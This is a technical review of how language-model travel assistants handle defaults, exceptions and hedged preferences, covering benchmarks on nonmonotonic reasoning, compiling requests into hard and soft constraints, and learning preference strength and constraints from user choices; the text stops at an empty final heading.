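Some models have dropped a generalisation as soon as they were shown an exception. In *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024) showed seven open-weight models exceptions, such as "Penguins don't fly", to generics the models had accepted, then asked again whether they agreed with the generics. Agreement fell significantly for all seven models, and to zero for four of them on abstract statements such as "Birds have property P". Leidinger and colleagues say this is in line with human reasoning, but also note that people go on believing that birds fly.

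Agreement also fell after supporting examples such as "Owls fly", dropping below 10% in one model. The models may therefore have been reacting to any added sentence. A travel assistant with this fault might delete the preference "usually the aisle" after the user books one window seat.

*Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) tested 28 models on 20 patterns of reasoning, including Tweety and the Nixon diamond. The models answered yes or no when asked whether a conclusion was reasonable. Some questions used invented words such as "zarpies" so the models couldn't rely on facts they already knew. The table gives average scores across all 28 models for four of the patterns. Guessing would score 50%.

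| What the model had to do | Example | Average correct |
|---|---|---|
| Apply a default | Birds fly and Tweety is a bird, so Tweety flies | 81% |
| Withhold the conclusion when a fact contradicts it | Birds fly, but Tweety is a bird that doesn't | 87% |
| Ignore an irrelevant fact | Tweety is also a sparrow | 76% |
| Keep the default for one item when another is an exception | Heavy blocks are on the table; heavy block A isn't, but heavy block B is | 59% |

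The last pattern is the closest to a traveller who once took a window seat and is now booking another flight.

The best models did much better than these averages. On 15 uncontroversial patterns, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 96% and an early GPT-4 scored 94%, while seven models performed near chance and three well below it. Even strong models were less reliable when defaults conflicted. On the Nixon diamond, GPT-4 models' scores ranged from below chance to 100%.

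Even a high score may not show that a model understands exceptions. When Kirkpatrick and Sterken asked whether "Tweety flies" follows *deductively* from "birds fly", the right answer was no, because Tweety could be an exception. The models answered this type of question correctly only 25% of the time on average. A model that reads "birds fly" as "all birds fly" would get the ordinary question right and this one wrong, as would a model that tends to say yes. An assistant that reads "I take the aisle" as "I always take the aisle" turns a default into a hard constraint.

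The models tested date mostly from 2023 and 2024, and asking them to reason step by step often made them less accurate. Among models that scored above 75% without this instruction, accuracy fell by 11 points on average, partly because they began to treat exceptions as counterexamples. Newer models that reason at length before answering tend to improve with more reasoning. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 1,440 formal problems about rules, exceptions and priorities. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 62% at its lowest reasoning setting and 82% at its highest.

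That was the best result among the models tested, which did not include Claude or OpenAI's proprietary models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 45% and the best Qwen models 39%. Most scores fell sharply as more rules interacted, with GPT-OSS-120B falling from 45% on the simplest third of the problems to 16% on the most complex. The answers were often nearly right, but one wrong rule can still lead an agent to make the wrong booking. Gemini 3.8 Flash did better on last-link problems (93%) than on weakest-link ones (72%), although the two sets contained different problems.

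Other recent tests found nearly the reverse of the 2024 error. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) gave nine models a set of default rules, then added one fact per turn and asked each time whether a conclusion still held. When a new fact defeated a conclusion that GPT-5.1 had accepted, the model changed its answer correctly only 3.5% of the time. GPT-5-mini recognised 95% of such facts as weakening the conclusion but gave the right new answer to only 20% of the questions. An assistant with this fault could acknowledge that the daughter is coming and still book a single aisle seat.

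Without extended reasoning, one model, Qwen3-32B, was 67 percentage points less accurate on facts that defeated its conclusion than on facts that supported it. Extended reasoning reduced that gap to about one point. A designer who relies on a model to apply exceptions should therefore leave reasoning on, and test both what the assistant says and what it books after a late change.

### Which generalisations models accept

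An assistant that writes its own notes also has to judge whether "takes the aisle" is a fair summary of a user's trips. Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, studied similar judgements about kinds of things. They had 12 models rate generics from −3 (reject) to +3 (accept), and compared some of the ratings with an equation fitted to people's answers in an earlier study:

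A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01PC

A is how acceptable the statement is, P is the percentage of cases with the property, and C is how strongly the property indicates that kind of thing, from −3 to +3. Raising C from 0 to 2 adds about 2.1 points to A when P is 10, but only 0.5 points when P is 90. This fits people's acceptance of "lions have manes", since a mane is a good sign that an animal is a lion.

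The models combined the two factors in the same direction as people, though less clearly. They also favoured properties characteristic of the kind. Their answers depended most on whether they judged the statement true, but they still rejected up to a quarter of the statements they judged true. Whether a property was dangerous or otherwise striking made almost no difference, although danger is important in some theories of generics.

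If models judge people's habits similarly, an assistant might not generalise from a single frightening event, even when the user would want a firm rule, such as after a severe reaction to a meal containing nuts. The study didn't test habits, so designers could check whether this happens.

*Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?* (Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues, 2024) used three Mistral models to estimate which quantity word best fitted generics people had written online. "All" and "most" were each the best fit for about 40% of the generics, and "some" for about 18%. Since a generic could mean any of these, this is a further reason to keep "usually" in the assistant's notes.

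### Adding exceptions as they arise

The main objection to default rules is that nobody can list every exception in advance, and the assistant will apply the default to any case left off the list. The user mentioned scenic routes and their daughter, but not aisle seats beside the toilets or the month after a knee operation, so the assistant will treat those cases as ordinary flights.

The computer scientist John McCarthy proposed a way to avoid listing every exception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* explains his approach, which is to presume that a situation contains as few abnormalities as the known facts allow. The aisle rule becomes "on any flight that is not abnormal for seating, choose the aisle", and the assistant presumes that a flight is normal until it learns otherwise. When the user mentions the knee operation, the assistant adds a line that makes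 flights that month abnormal for seating and leaves the original rule unchanged.

A default would be almost useless without a presumption that additional details are irrelevant unless there is reason to think otherwise. Delgrande and Schaub describe cautious logics in which birds fly by default but a *green* bird can't be presumed to fly, because greenness might matter. An assistant built on such a logic couldn't apply a user's usual preference for aisle seats to a Tuesday flight without first establishing that the day makes no difference.

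Whether an assistant can safely learn exceptions from the user's corrections depends on how much harm a missing exception could do. If the assistant doesn't know about an exception to a seat preference, the user may have one uncomfortable flight and can then correct the assistant. A missing exception for a nut allergy could put the user in hospital, so the assistant should ask about allergies before it applies any default to meals. A correction may also leave the scope of the exception unclear. If the user switches to a window seat on a Friday evening flight to Lisbon, the reason could be the day, the hour or the city, and the assistant would need to see further choices to tell which.

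A growing list also creates more conflicts between rules. Delgrande and Schaub's method finds the smallest sets of rules that conflict and differ in specificity, then writes the necessary exceptions into the more general rules. It leaves ties such as the Nixon diamond unresolved, and the assistant can ask the user to settle those. Language models make more mistakes as rules interact, so a sensible design would use the model to recognise that a route is scenic or that the daughter is on the booking, and a conventional program to apply the rules. Deveci and colleagues cite a system, LLM-ASPIC+, that divides the work similarly.

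The same program could attach an amount to each rule, such as $40 for the aisle by default, $25 for the window on scenic routes and $200 for sitting with the daughter. The rules would determine which amount applies to a flight, and the assistant would pay a surcharge only if it was lower than that amount. If the list lacked an exception for seats beside the toilets, the assistant might still book an aisle seat there, but it would not pay more than $40 extra for it.

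## Translating a user's sentence into hard and soft constraints

Before the assistant can apply weights, rankings or default rules to the travel request, it has to turn the user's sentence into conditions that a program can check and decide which of them a flight is allowed to fail.

### From the sentence to a record

The assistant starts by splitting the request into its four clauses. Commas don't reliably show where one preference ends. If the user had written "I usually take an aisle seat, unless it costs extra", the words after the comma would limit the preference before it, so the assistant would have to store the two together.

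Next, the agent sets the hedge aside and writes the rest of each clause as a condition it can check against flight data. "Fare below $300" is easy to check. "Overnight" needs a definition, because timetables list departure and arrival times, and people could disagree about whether a flight that leaves at 10 p.m. and lands at 1 a.m. counts.

The assistant then classifies each clause as hard or soft, and here only the overnight ban is hard. How much the other three clauses can affect the booking depends on what the designer means by a preference. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) defines one as a rule for choosing between options that complete the task equally well. A preference in this sense is narrower than a soft constraint, because the aisle seat could only break ties and would never justify paying $30 more.

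After recording the force of each constraint, the assistant records its scope and then its weight or rank. The user said almost nothing about scope. They also didn't say which of the three soft preferences matters most, so the assistant can only rank them equally.

| Field | Seat | Meal | Price | Overnight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's words | "I usually take an aisle seat" | "I mostly eat vegetarian" | "ideally keep it under $300" | "never book me overnight" |
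| Condition | aisle seat | vegetarian meal | fare below $300 | no overnight flying |
| Force | soft | soft | soft | hard |
| Scope | flights taken alone (guess) | flights with a meal (guess) | this trip (guess) | all flights |
| Frequency | most | most | not stated | every flight |
| Rank | tied | tied | tied | not needed |
| Still open | what an aisle seat is worth | a few meals with meat, or a little meat in many | the flight or the whole trip | which hours count |

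The last step is to check the record by applying it to the four flights. Flights B and C tie, with one broken soft preference each. The tie shows that the record doesn't include how much the user values an aisle seat, so the assistant can present both flights to the user.

The record should include the user's own words because several of the other entries are guesses. If "flights taken alone" turns out to be wrong, the assistant can reinterpret the original sentence, whereas a paraphrase may already have changed how firm the request was. Hart (2026) found in *The Deontic Gap* that AI-generated text uses "must", "should" and "have to" less often than people's writing does. Hart studied general writing, not notes about preferences, so this is only a hint that a model's summary might soften a firm request. The assistant should also keep the record outside the conversation, since models can lose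 such details when they shorten a long conversation.

### What "must" and "should" reveal about force

Technical standards fix the meanings of a few words so that readers don't have to guess how binding a requirement is. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines these words for documents that specify how the internet works. "MUST" marks an absolute requirement. "SHOULD" means that there may be valid reasons to ignore the item in particular circumstances, but anyone doing so must first understand and weigh the full implications. "MAY" makes the item optional. *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words* (Leiba, 2017) clarifies that only the capitalised words carry these meanings, so a user who types "you should get me an aisle seat" is not using "should" in this defined sense.

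"SHOULD book an aisle seat" therefore works much like a default rule, and neither specifies whether saving $30 is a good enough reason to choose C over B.

Designers have begun to use keywords such as SHOULD with AI agents. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes that websites use them in guidelines for visiting agents, for example to discourage automated bulk bookings. *One Step at a Time* (2026) reports that the success rate of one model, DeepSeek V3.2, rose from 61% to 83% across 12 domains when written procedures were rewritten to include the keywords, name the exact tool for each step, give thresholds for decisions and explain what to do in unusual cases. Adding the keywords alone made almost no difference. By analogy, "the fare SHOULD be under $300" would probably help a travel assistant less than "if no suitable fare is under $300, show the cheapest one above it".

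Ordinary modal words are a less dependable guide. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" to everyday sentences that expressed no obligation. GPT-4o classified 2% of the sentences as obligations without these words and 98% with them. Averaged across models, sentences with "must" were classified as obligations 86% of the time and those with "should" 79%, so the models hardly distinguished two words that Bradner carefully separated. The added words also affected people, but less. On a scale from 0 to 5, people's average rating of how obligatory a sentence was rose from 1.9 to 3.3, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.1 to 4.9.

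Part of this effect may come from the question. Park and colleagues asked whether each sentence was "deontic", a linguistic term that can cover advice as well as strict duty, so answering yes to "you should have an umbrella when it rains" is not clearly wrong. When they asked whether a sentence mandated compliance in all cases, GPT-4o answered yes for almost none of the everyday sentences, with or without a modal word, but some other models still did. The added modal words also made no consistent difference in 110 scenarios where someone was unable to meet an obligation. A designer should therefore ask the model a question closer to the decision, such as whether a flight that fails the condition could still be acceptable. It also helps to show the models two example sentences of each kind and ask them to explain their reasoning, which cut the share of everyday sentences they misclassified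 from 88% to 28% on average.

The models in that study date from 2024, and newer ones differ sharply from one another. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested agents on rules worded with eight verbs of varying strength. GPT-OSS, Qwen 3.5 and Llama 4 complied almost every time whatever the verb, while Grok and DeepSeek complied far less when the wording was weaker than a command. If a travel assistant relied on the word "should" in its prompt, switching models could turn a preference into a strict rule or cause it to be ignored. Storing the strength of each constraint in a separate field, which an ordinary program reads and enforces, avoids this.

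### Compiling the request into an optimisation problem

In *From Word Models to World Models*, Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023) proposed having a language model translate sentences into a formal language and a separate program do the reasoning. Goel and colleagues' method, ASTOR, applies this idea to hard and soft constraints.

The language model translates the request in a single attempt, and its output must follow a grammar, a set of rules for what counts as a well-formed problem. It first declares the options, the fixed data (such as fares) and the decisions to make. It then writes each requirement as a hard constraint and each preference as a soft one. A soft constraint has a condition and can have a "guard", which limits when the preference applies. For the aisle seat, the condition would be "the seat is on the aisle" and the guard could be "the user is travelling alone". If the guard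 is false, a window seat carries no penalty. The soft constraint also has fields for its weight or priority, for a measure of how badly an option violates the condition, and for the source text. A conventional program then repairs small syntax errors, checks the structure and converts the result into code for Gurobi, a commercial solver, which picks the flight.

Goel and colleagues proved that the grammar can express every problem in a broad class and nothing outside it. A correct translation therefore exists for every problem in the class, but the model still has to find it.

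The model must also either add up weighted penalties or rank preferences in tiers, and this choice can change the result. For example, Alice, a nurse, works eight-hour shifts, has Wednesday off and must work at least 16 hours between Monday and Friday. She strongly prefers to work Monday and Tuesday and slightly prefers to work Thursday, and her manager wants to minimise her hours. With penalties of 3 for each strong preference and 1 for the slight one, she works only Monday and Tuesday, because working Thursday would add eight hours to avoid one point of penalty. With tiers, she also works Thursday, because the manager's preference for fewer hours only breaks ties.

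The grammar handles hedges about amount better than hedges about frequency. In a tiered problem, every broken preference counts as one violation, so a $301 fare breaks a $300 limit as badly as a $540 fare does. A weighted problem can count the dollars over the limit instead. The grammar has no field for frequency. The model could express "an aisle seat on at least seven of ten flights" as a condition on a count, but only if the problem included all ten flights.

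To test such translations, Goel and colleagues built SoftOR, a benchmark of 355 problems in four parts. In COMPASS, the model must find one option that meets as many equally important wishes as possible. In TravelPlanner, it must plan a trip with transport, hotels and restaurants. LexiBench covers more complicated orderings, some with four or five levels and some that the model must infer from comparisons. For the nurse rosters, the model must turn phrases such as "slightly prefers" back into numerical penalties.

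In the TravelPlanner problems, wording shows how binding each requirement is, and a list of cues determines the correct answer. "Must", "need" and "cannot" mark hard constraints, "should" and "plan to" mark strong preferences, and "prefer" and "ideally" mark weak ones. Any unrecognised expression becomes a weak preference and is flagged for someone to review. The common cues that Goel and colleagues list do not include "usually", "mostly" or "never", so an assistant that applied the list literally would record "never book me overnight" as a weak preference. This problem does not arise in the benchmark because all 180 trips contain a recognised cue, but real users will use expressions that are not on the list.

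The table shows the percentage of problems each method solved, except for the nurse rosters, where it shows the number solved out of 15. Only optimal solutions counted.

| Method | COMPASS | TravelPlanner | LexiBench | Nurse rosters | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct (the model answers by itself) | 56.5 | 75.0 | 5.3 | 0 | 52.7 |
| ORThought (agents write and debug code) | 96.5 | 80.0 | 66.7 | 8 | 80.0 |
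| Chain-of-thought (reasoning, then solver code) | 95.3 | 77.2 | 80.0 | 9 | 81.4 |
| Codegen (solver code straight away) | 98.8 | 76.1 | 89.3 | 9 | 83.7 |
| Chain-of-Experts (a panel of agents) | 98.8 | 79.4 | 89.3 | 7 | 84.8 |
| ASTOR | 98.8 | 85.0 | 92.0 | 8 | 88.5 |

Using a solver matters far more than using this particular grammar. Every method that ran its formulation through a solver beat the direct answers by at least 27 percentage points. On a smaller sample, giving the direct method the grammar as a reasoning aid, without compiling the result, made no difference. ASTOR's lead over Chain-of-Experts is 13 problems, ten of them in TravelPlanner.

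These results come from Gemini 3.7 Flash, except for the rosters, which used Gemini 3.8 Flash. On 45 of the problems, ASTOR also came first when run with GPT-5 and tied for first when run with Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the weaker Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, it solved 27%, compared with 44% for plain solver code, so a small model may do better with a programming language it was trained on.

Guessing weights from words seems to have made some rosters slightly worse. ASTOR missed the best roster in seven cases, by one to four penalty points. When Goel and colleagues supplied the weights, every method that used a solver found the best roster whenever it produced a valid one, although some attempts failed.

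ASTOR failed on 41 problems, and only one failure was technical. In LexiBench, five of its six errors came from adding preferences and cost together when cost should only have broken ties. One request for a laptop listed five equal wishes and said that the cheaper laptop wins. ASTOR added the price to the wishes and chose a laptop that met three of them when another met four. In the sixth error, the request said which wishes to give up first, in the form "we would sooner run without X than without Y", and ASTOR reversed the order.

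Confusing hard and soft constraints was less damaging. Of the 124 preferences in a set of TravelPlanner problems, ASTOR wrongly made 17 hard, and it made the opposite mistake with five of the 116 hard constraints. Eleven of the 17 errors were harmless because the best plan met the preference anyway, and none of the five caused a failure. A live assistant can't count on such errors being harmless. If it recorded a user's ban on overnight flights as a preference, it would book an overnight flight on a day when there were no others.

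A solver also can't detect a clause that the model left out. On 435 conventional problems with only hard constraints, wrong answers more often scored better than the correct answer than worse, which suggests that the models had dropped a constraint. Comparing the record with the user's words, clause by clause, is a better way to find omissions than running the solver.

### When no option satisfies every preference

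In the travel example, no flight meets all four conditions, so the assistant has to choose which to give up. *AWARE-US* (Kurmaz, 2026) tested how well agents make this choice with 122 requests for cars. Each request has fixed requirements, such as the make and transmission, and two or four preferences, such as a maximum price or a minimum year. No car in the database satisfies all the preferences. Each simulated buyer has random weights for the preferences and a short self-description, written by GPT-5, that implies those weights. The agent questions the buyer, drops the preference that seems to matter least and recommends a car.

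Kurmaz compared three ways to infer importance. With local weighting, the agent asks about one preference at a time and gives it a score from 0 to 1 based on the wording of that answer. With global weighting, it reads the whole conversation and divides the weight among all the preferences. With pairwise ranking, it compares every pair of preferences in both orders, judges which matters more, and counts the wins. Two baselines ignore importance. The greedy one drops whichever preference leaves the fewest cars, as long as it leaves at least one, and the other uses a solver to identify which conditions conflict.

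The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. The first number in each cell is the percentage of requests where the agent dropped the right preference, and the second is the percentage where it also recommended the right car.

| Method | Four preferences, only one worth dropping | Four preferences, any one will do | Two preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local weighting | 46 / 44 | 55 / 48 | 63 / 59 |
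| Global weighting | 66 / 24 | 40 / 25 | 66 / 24 |
| Pairwise ranking | 49 / 17 | 13 / 10 | 49 / 22 |
| Greedy | 44 / 20 | 13 / 13 | 49 / 49 |
| Solver's account | 15 / 5 | 10 / 5 | 22 / 17 |

The middle column is the best test of whether an agent understands the buyer. When only one preference is worth dropping, an agent that had recorded all four correctly could find it by trying each in turn, without knowing the buyer's priorities. The low scores in that column must therefore come largely from preferences that the agent missed or misread. A random choice would be right half the time with two preferences and a quarter of the time with four interchangeable ones, where local weighting scored 55%.

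Local weighting also found no car for 34% of requests in the setting where only one preference was worth dropping. Falling back on the greedy method fixed this and hardly changed how often the agent dropped the right preference. Fine-tuning raised local weighting's share of correct cars from 36% to 48%, but the test set had only about 25 requests, so the gain was three cars. The largest model had nine billion parameters, so current frontier models would probably score higher.

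In the travel example, dropping the vegetarian meal would not help, because no daytime flight meets the other conditions. The assistant has to give up either the aisle seat or the $300 limit. If the user had added "but the aisle's no big deal", local weighting would give the seat a low score and lead to flight C. Global weighting could also use a remark from later in the conversation, such as a mention of a bad knee. If the assistant relaxes the price limit, it should raise it in stages rather than remove it, since $320 is enough to admit flight B.

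### Letting users label their constraints

The user could instead decide which constraints are hard. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a planning tool in which people type constraints in their own words and mark each one as hard or soft. An earlier version had a strictness slider, but users struggled to choose a number or predict its effect.

To check hard constraints, the tool uses a language model to translate each one into temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "A must happen before B", and then back into plain English for the user to approve. Another model converts the proposed plan into a formal description. A model checker, a program that searches every state of the plan for violations, then lists the rules the plan breaks. For soft constraints, a language model rates the plan from one to five stars and explains the rating.

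Lee and colleagues tested the translation on 36 hard constraints from their user study. The output was 83% similar to a human translation, but this measures how many characters one would have to change, not how many rules were right. Most discrepancies were in the names of things, such as "mom external battery charger" for "mom takes battery charger". The checker can fail if the plan uses a different name. Another error changed a rule's meaning by turning "At least one snack must be given to the cook during the cooking process" into a rule that someone must give a snack at some point. Converted plans were 97% similar, but that test covered only three plans.

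Twelve everyday users tried the tool with both kinds of constraint, with each kind alone and with neither. They rated it more useful and more satisfying with both than with neither, and made fewer rounds of corrections. They also preferred both to hard constraints alone, which took about three minutes to check and discouraged experimenting. They needed fewer corrections with both than with soft constraints alone, but did not rate the tool significantly higher. The evidence that labeling constraints as hard or soft saves work is therefore stronger than the evidence that a hard category makes people happier with the result.

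The label also raised users' expectations. They tolerated a missed preference, but six of the 12 were frustrated when the tool misread a hard constraint or overlooked a violation, and one called such an error a "deal breaker". The judge impressed them less. Five found its explanations wordy or more like opinions, and one objected that a plan that broke hard rules had received five stars.

Six professionals, including a construction superintendent and an accountant, relied mainly on hard constraints and often left the soft ones blank. They struggled to remember all the rules they normally follow without thinking. Many of their rules, such as a $3,500 budget or at least one faculty speaker, also didn't suit temporal logic. The travel request has the same mismatch, since checking a fare limit only requires comparing two numbers.

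### Inferring the label or asking for it

Neither study compares the two approaches directly. Goel and colleagues did not include users, and Lee and colleagues did not test a version in which the model chose the labels. But their results do show where each approach has drawbacks.

Inference takes no effort from the user, but its mistakes are hard to see. ASTOR was about three times as likely to make a preference too strict as to make a requirement too lenient, and an overly strict preference can hide a cheaper flight. The benchmark's wording was clearer than most people's, and its correct answers followed the researchers' convention about what "should" means.

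Labelling lets users decide whether each constraint is hard or soft, but they may not know yet. Five of the everyday users changed a constraint from soft to hard only after seeing a plan that neglected it. Similarly, the travellers interviewed by Sun and colleagues discovered what they wanted while looking at options. A label also has only two values, so marking both the aisle seat and the $300 limit as soft leaves B and C tied.

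A sensible compromise is for the assistant to label each constraint as hard or soft and let the user correct the labels. Before searching, the assistant could write, "I'll rule out overnight flights, and aim for an aisle seat, a vegetarian meal and a fare under $300." A user who needs the aisle for medical reasons can object in a few words, and anyone else can ignore the message. The assistant can then mark each label as confirmed or inferred, so it doesn't later mistake its guess for something the user said.

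## Learning the strength of a preference from choices and corrections

Labelling the user's preference for an aisle seat "soft" doesn't show how much they would pay for one. The user may not know the amount, but each booking gives the assistant some evidence about it.

The simplest approach is to count. Suppose the assistant reads "usually" as about 70%, close to the averages people give for similar words. It can record how sure it is of that figure with a Beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a proportion using two numbers. Beta(7, 3) has a mean of 7/10, or 0.70, and gives the user's word the same weight as a log of ten flights with seven on the aisle. The user then makes 12 trips and sits on the aisle on six of them. The assistant adds the new counts to the old ones:

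Beta(7 + 6, 3 + 6) = Beta(13, 9), with a mean of 13/22, or about 0.59

The new estimate lies between the 70% from the word and the 50% from the trips, and it stays closer to 70% the more weight the designer gives the word. Beta(70, 30) also has a mean of 0.70, but the same 12 trips would lower it only to 0.68. The starting numbers should be smaller when a user says "I think I usually take the aisle" than when the user says it without "I think".

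The calculation also assumes that the user said "usually" before the 12 trips. If they said it afterwards, the word partly summarises those trips, and adding the counts uses the same evidence twice.

### Separating taste from prices

A more serious flaw appears when the assistant looks at what the aisle seats cost.

| Surcharge for the aisle | Trips | Seat taken |
|---|---|---|
| $0, $0, $10, $15, $20, $30 | 6 | aisle |
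| $50, $60, $70, $90 | 4 | window |
| none left | 2 | window |

This user took every aisle seat that cost $30 or less and turned down every one that cost $50 or more. The count of six out of 12 therefore depends on the airlines' prices and seat availability as well as the user's taste. If every flight had offered an aisle seat at no charge, the user would probably have chosen the aisle on all 12.

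A choice model separates the two by predicting each decision from the options available at the time:

P(aisle) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(v − c)))

Here c is the surcharge, v is what the aisle seat is worth to the user in dollars, and β measures how consistently the user acts on that value. If v is $40 and β is 0.1, the user takes a free aisle seat 98% of the time, a $30 one 73% of the time and a $50 one 27% of the time. The calculation leaves out the two sold-out flights because the user had no choice to make.

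Suppose the assistant initially considers v equally likely to be $15, $40 or $75. After the ten real choices, the probabilities are about 4%, 95% and 1%. The count predicts a 59% chance that the user will choose an aisle seat whether it costs $50 or is free, while the choice model predicts 27% at $50 and 98% when it is free.

Another traveller might have had the option of an aisle seat at no extra charge on all 12 trips and taken it on six. The count would be the same, but the best estimate of v would be about $0.

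In this model, the agent can still use the word "usually" to make a first guess at v. If this user normally faces a surcharge of about $25 and pays it 70% of the time, v is about $33.

The model can't separate v from β unless prices vary. If every aisle seat had cost $20 and the user had taken 80% of them, v could be $34 for a very consistent person (β of 0.1) or $159 for an erratic one (β of 0.01). The model also counts any influence the designer left out as taste. If the user sat by the window twice to be next to their daughter, the estimate of v falls unless the model includes who was travelling.

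### How the user describes a choice

Options usually differ in several ways, so a choice between them may not reveal which difference mattered. A user who picks flight B ($320, aisle) over flight C ($290, window) might want the aisle seat or might like expensive flights. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) also used the words of the request to infer the user's preferences. Someone who asks for "the JetBlue flight" when they could have called it "the expensive one" has shown that the airline mattered to them.

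Their model assumes that people choose their words for two reasons, to get the right flight now and to describe what they like in general:

P(words) = α × P(words that pick out the best flight) + (1 − α) × P(words that describe the preferences)

The assistant infers which preferences would make someone likely to say the words. The model uses a many-option version of the choice formula above to find which flight is best under given preferences.

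Lin and colleagues tested this with pairs of people playing a flight-booking game. One player had hidden weights on eight flight features, and the other chose among three flights each round. Using both parts of the formula improved accuracy by a relative 12% over treating the words only as a way to identify a flight. Even when some players tried to list all their preferences, their trade-offs between features stayed ambiguous, so an assistant would still need to see choices at different prices.

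### Inferring what a person avoids

Choices can also show that a user has a rule they never mentioned. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals from their behaviour, and constraint inference uses the same kind of evidence to infer what they prohibit. If someone repeatedly passes up an option that would have served their goal better, they may have a rule against it.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a formula. They assume that the person's goal is known and look for the constraint C that makes the observed behaviour most probable:

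choose C to maximise P(Ξ⁻), subject to D ∩ Ξ⁻ = ∅

D is the set of things the person did, and Ξ⁻ is the set of things that C would forbid. P(Ξ⁻) is the probability that someone without the constraint would have done one of the forbidden things. The best constraint makes this probability as high as possible without forbidding anything the person did. With the formula alone, the best constraint would forbid everything the person had not been seen doing, so the algorithm considers simple constraints one at a time and stops when another one barely improves the fit.

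If a user has never chosen an option, that is strong evidence of a ban only when their other preferences would often have led them to choose it. Suppose a user's other trade-offs imply that they would book an overnight flight on 30% of trips, because those are often cheapest. If they book none in ten trips, that record is about 35 times as likely with a ban on overnight flights as without one (1/0.7¹⁰). If overnight flights were rarely good value and the expected share was only 2%, the same record would be just 1.2 times as likely with a ban.

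Scobee and Sastry also tried the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. It correctly found the obstacle in the middle, but it also wrongly marked three other squares as forbidden.

For larger problems, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list of candidate constraints with a neural network ζ that scores each action from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (allowed). They train it to maximise

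(1/N) Σ [βr(τᵢ) + log ζ(τᵢ)] − log ∫ exp(βr(τ)) ζ(τ) dτ

where r is the known reward and each τ is a complete course of action. The first part favours allowing what the person did, and the second favours forbidding attractive things that the person did not do.

Both methods need to know the goal in advance. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that different combinations of goals and constraints can produce the same behaviour. A user who has never flown overnight may have a strict rule against it, or may value a night's sleep at $200 and never have been offered a saving that large. More bookings at the same prices would not show which explanation is right.

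### Constraints that allow exceptions

Scobee and Sastry's method cannot represent "usually", because it infers only constraints that the observed behaviour never breaks. A single window seat in a hundred flights rules out the constraint "always the aisle". Scobee and Sastry acknowledged this limit and suggested relaxing the requirement. Anwar and colleagues defined a budget for violations, where a budget of zero makes a constraint hard and a larger one makes it soft, but they studied only hard constraints.

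Later methods allow for people who sometimes break a constraint. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021) gives each constraint a penalty, like the earlier $40 one, but estimates it from behaviour and subtracts it from the known reward. An occasional window seat lowers the estimated penalty instead of ruling the constraint out.

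Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, instead infer a limit that holds on average. Under their reading, "do not use more than 3 units of energy" permits 5 units on one run if other runs use less. The method alternates between two steps:

1. Find the behaviour that earns the most reward while keeping its average cost within the budget.
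2. Raise the cost of that behaviour as far as possible while keeping the average cost of the person's own behaviour within the budget.

The cycle ends when the best behaviour within the budget matches the person's. The budget stays fixed, and the method learns how much of it each action uses. If the budget is 1 per ten flights and a window seat uses a third, the user can have three window seats in ten flights, and the other seven meet the 70% frequency target. Gaurav and colleagues proved that an idealised version of the method reaches the person's behaviour, but the version they ran has no such guarantee.

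A third kind of soft constraint uses probability. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a score that estimates how likely a course of action is to count as acceptable. This likelihood is easy to confuse with how often the user chooses something. An assistant that sees a 70% chance that the user accepts window seats is uncertain about a fixed fact, but it could be completely certain that the user habitually takes an aisle seat on 70% of flights.

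Recent work mostly concerns robots, but some of it carries over to bookings. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that methods for inferring constraints from behavior tend to mark both what a person avoids and the situations that make it unavoidable. For example, a user who refuses overnight flights will avoid evening connections where the only onward flight is overnight. An assistant could wrongly conclude that they dislike all evening connections, and then reject a good one at an airport with a later flight home that evening.

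*ILCL* (2025) infers constraints on the order of events, so it could learn that a user never books an early flight the morning after a late arrival. Another obstacle is that passive methods may need many examples. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) reduces the number by requesting demonstrations in the situations where the constraint is least certain. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, address how to balance caution and reward. An agent that copies only what it has seen misses good options, but one that strays further may break a rule.

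Users can also state constraints in free text, and the agent can learn which behaviour would violate them. Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Text to Trajectory*, trained a model on sentences such as "Don't drive car after you drink wine", each paired with a course of action that breaks it. The model learns to place matching pairs close together, so a new course of action close to a sentence probably violates it. A second component assigns part of the cost to earlier steps, such as the drinking, so the agent gets feedback on them before the violation occurs. Agents trained this way broke constraints up to four times less often than agents trained with the true cost function, while earning similar rewards.

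In Dong and colleagues' formulation, the number of violations the agent may commit depends on the sentence, so "rarely touch the lava" could allow more violations than "never touch the lava". But their examples all have firm limits, such as "more than 5 minutes", so hedged sentences remain untested.

### Combining words with corrections

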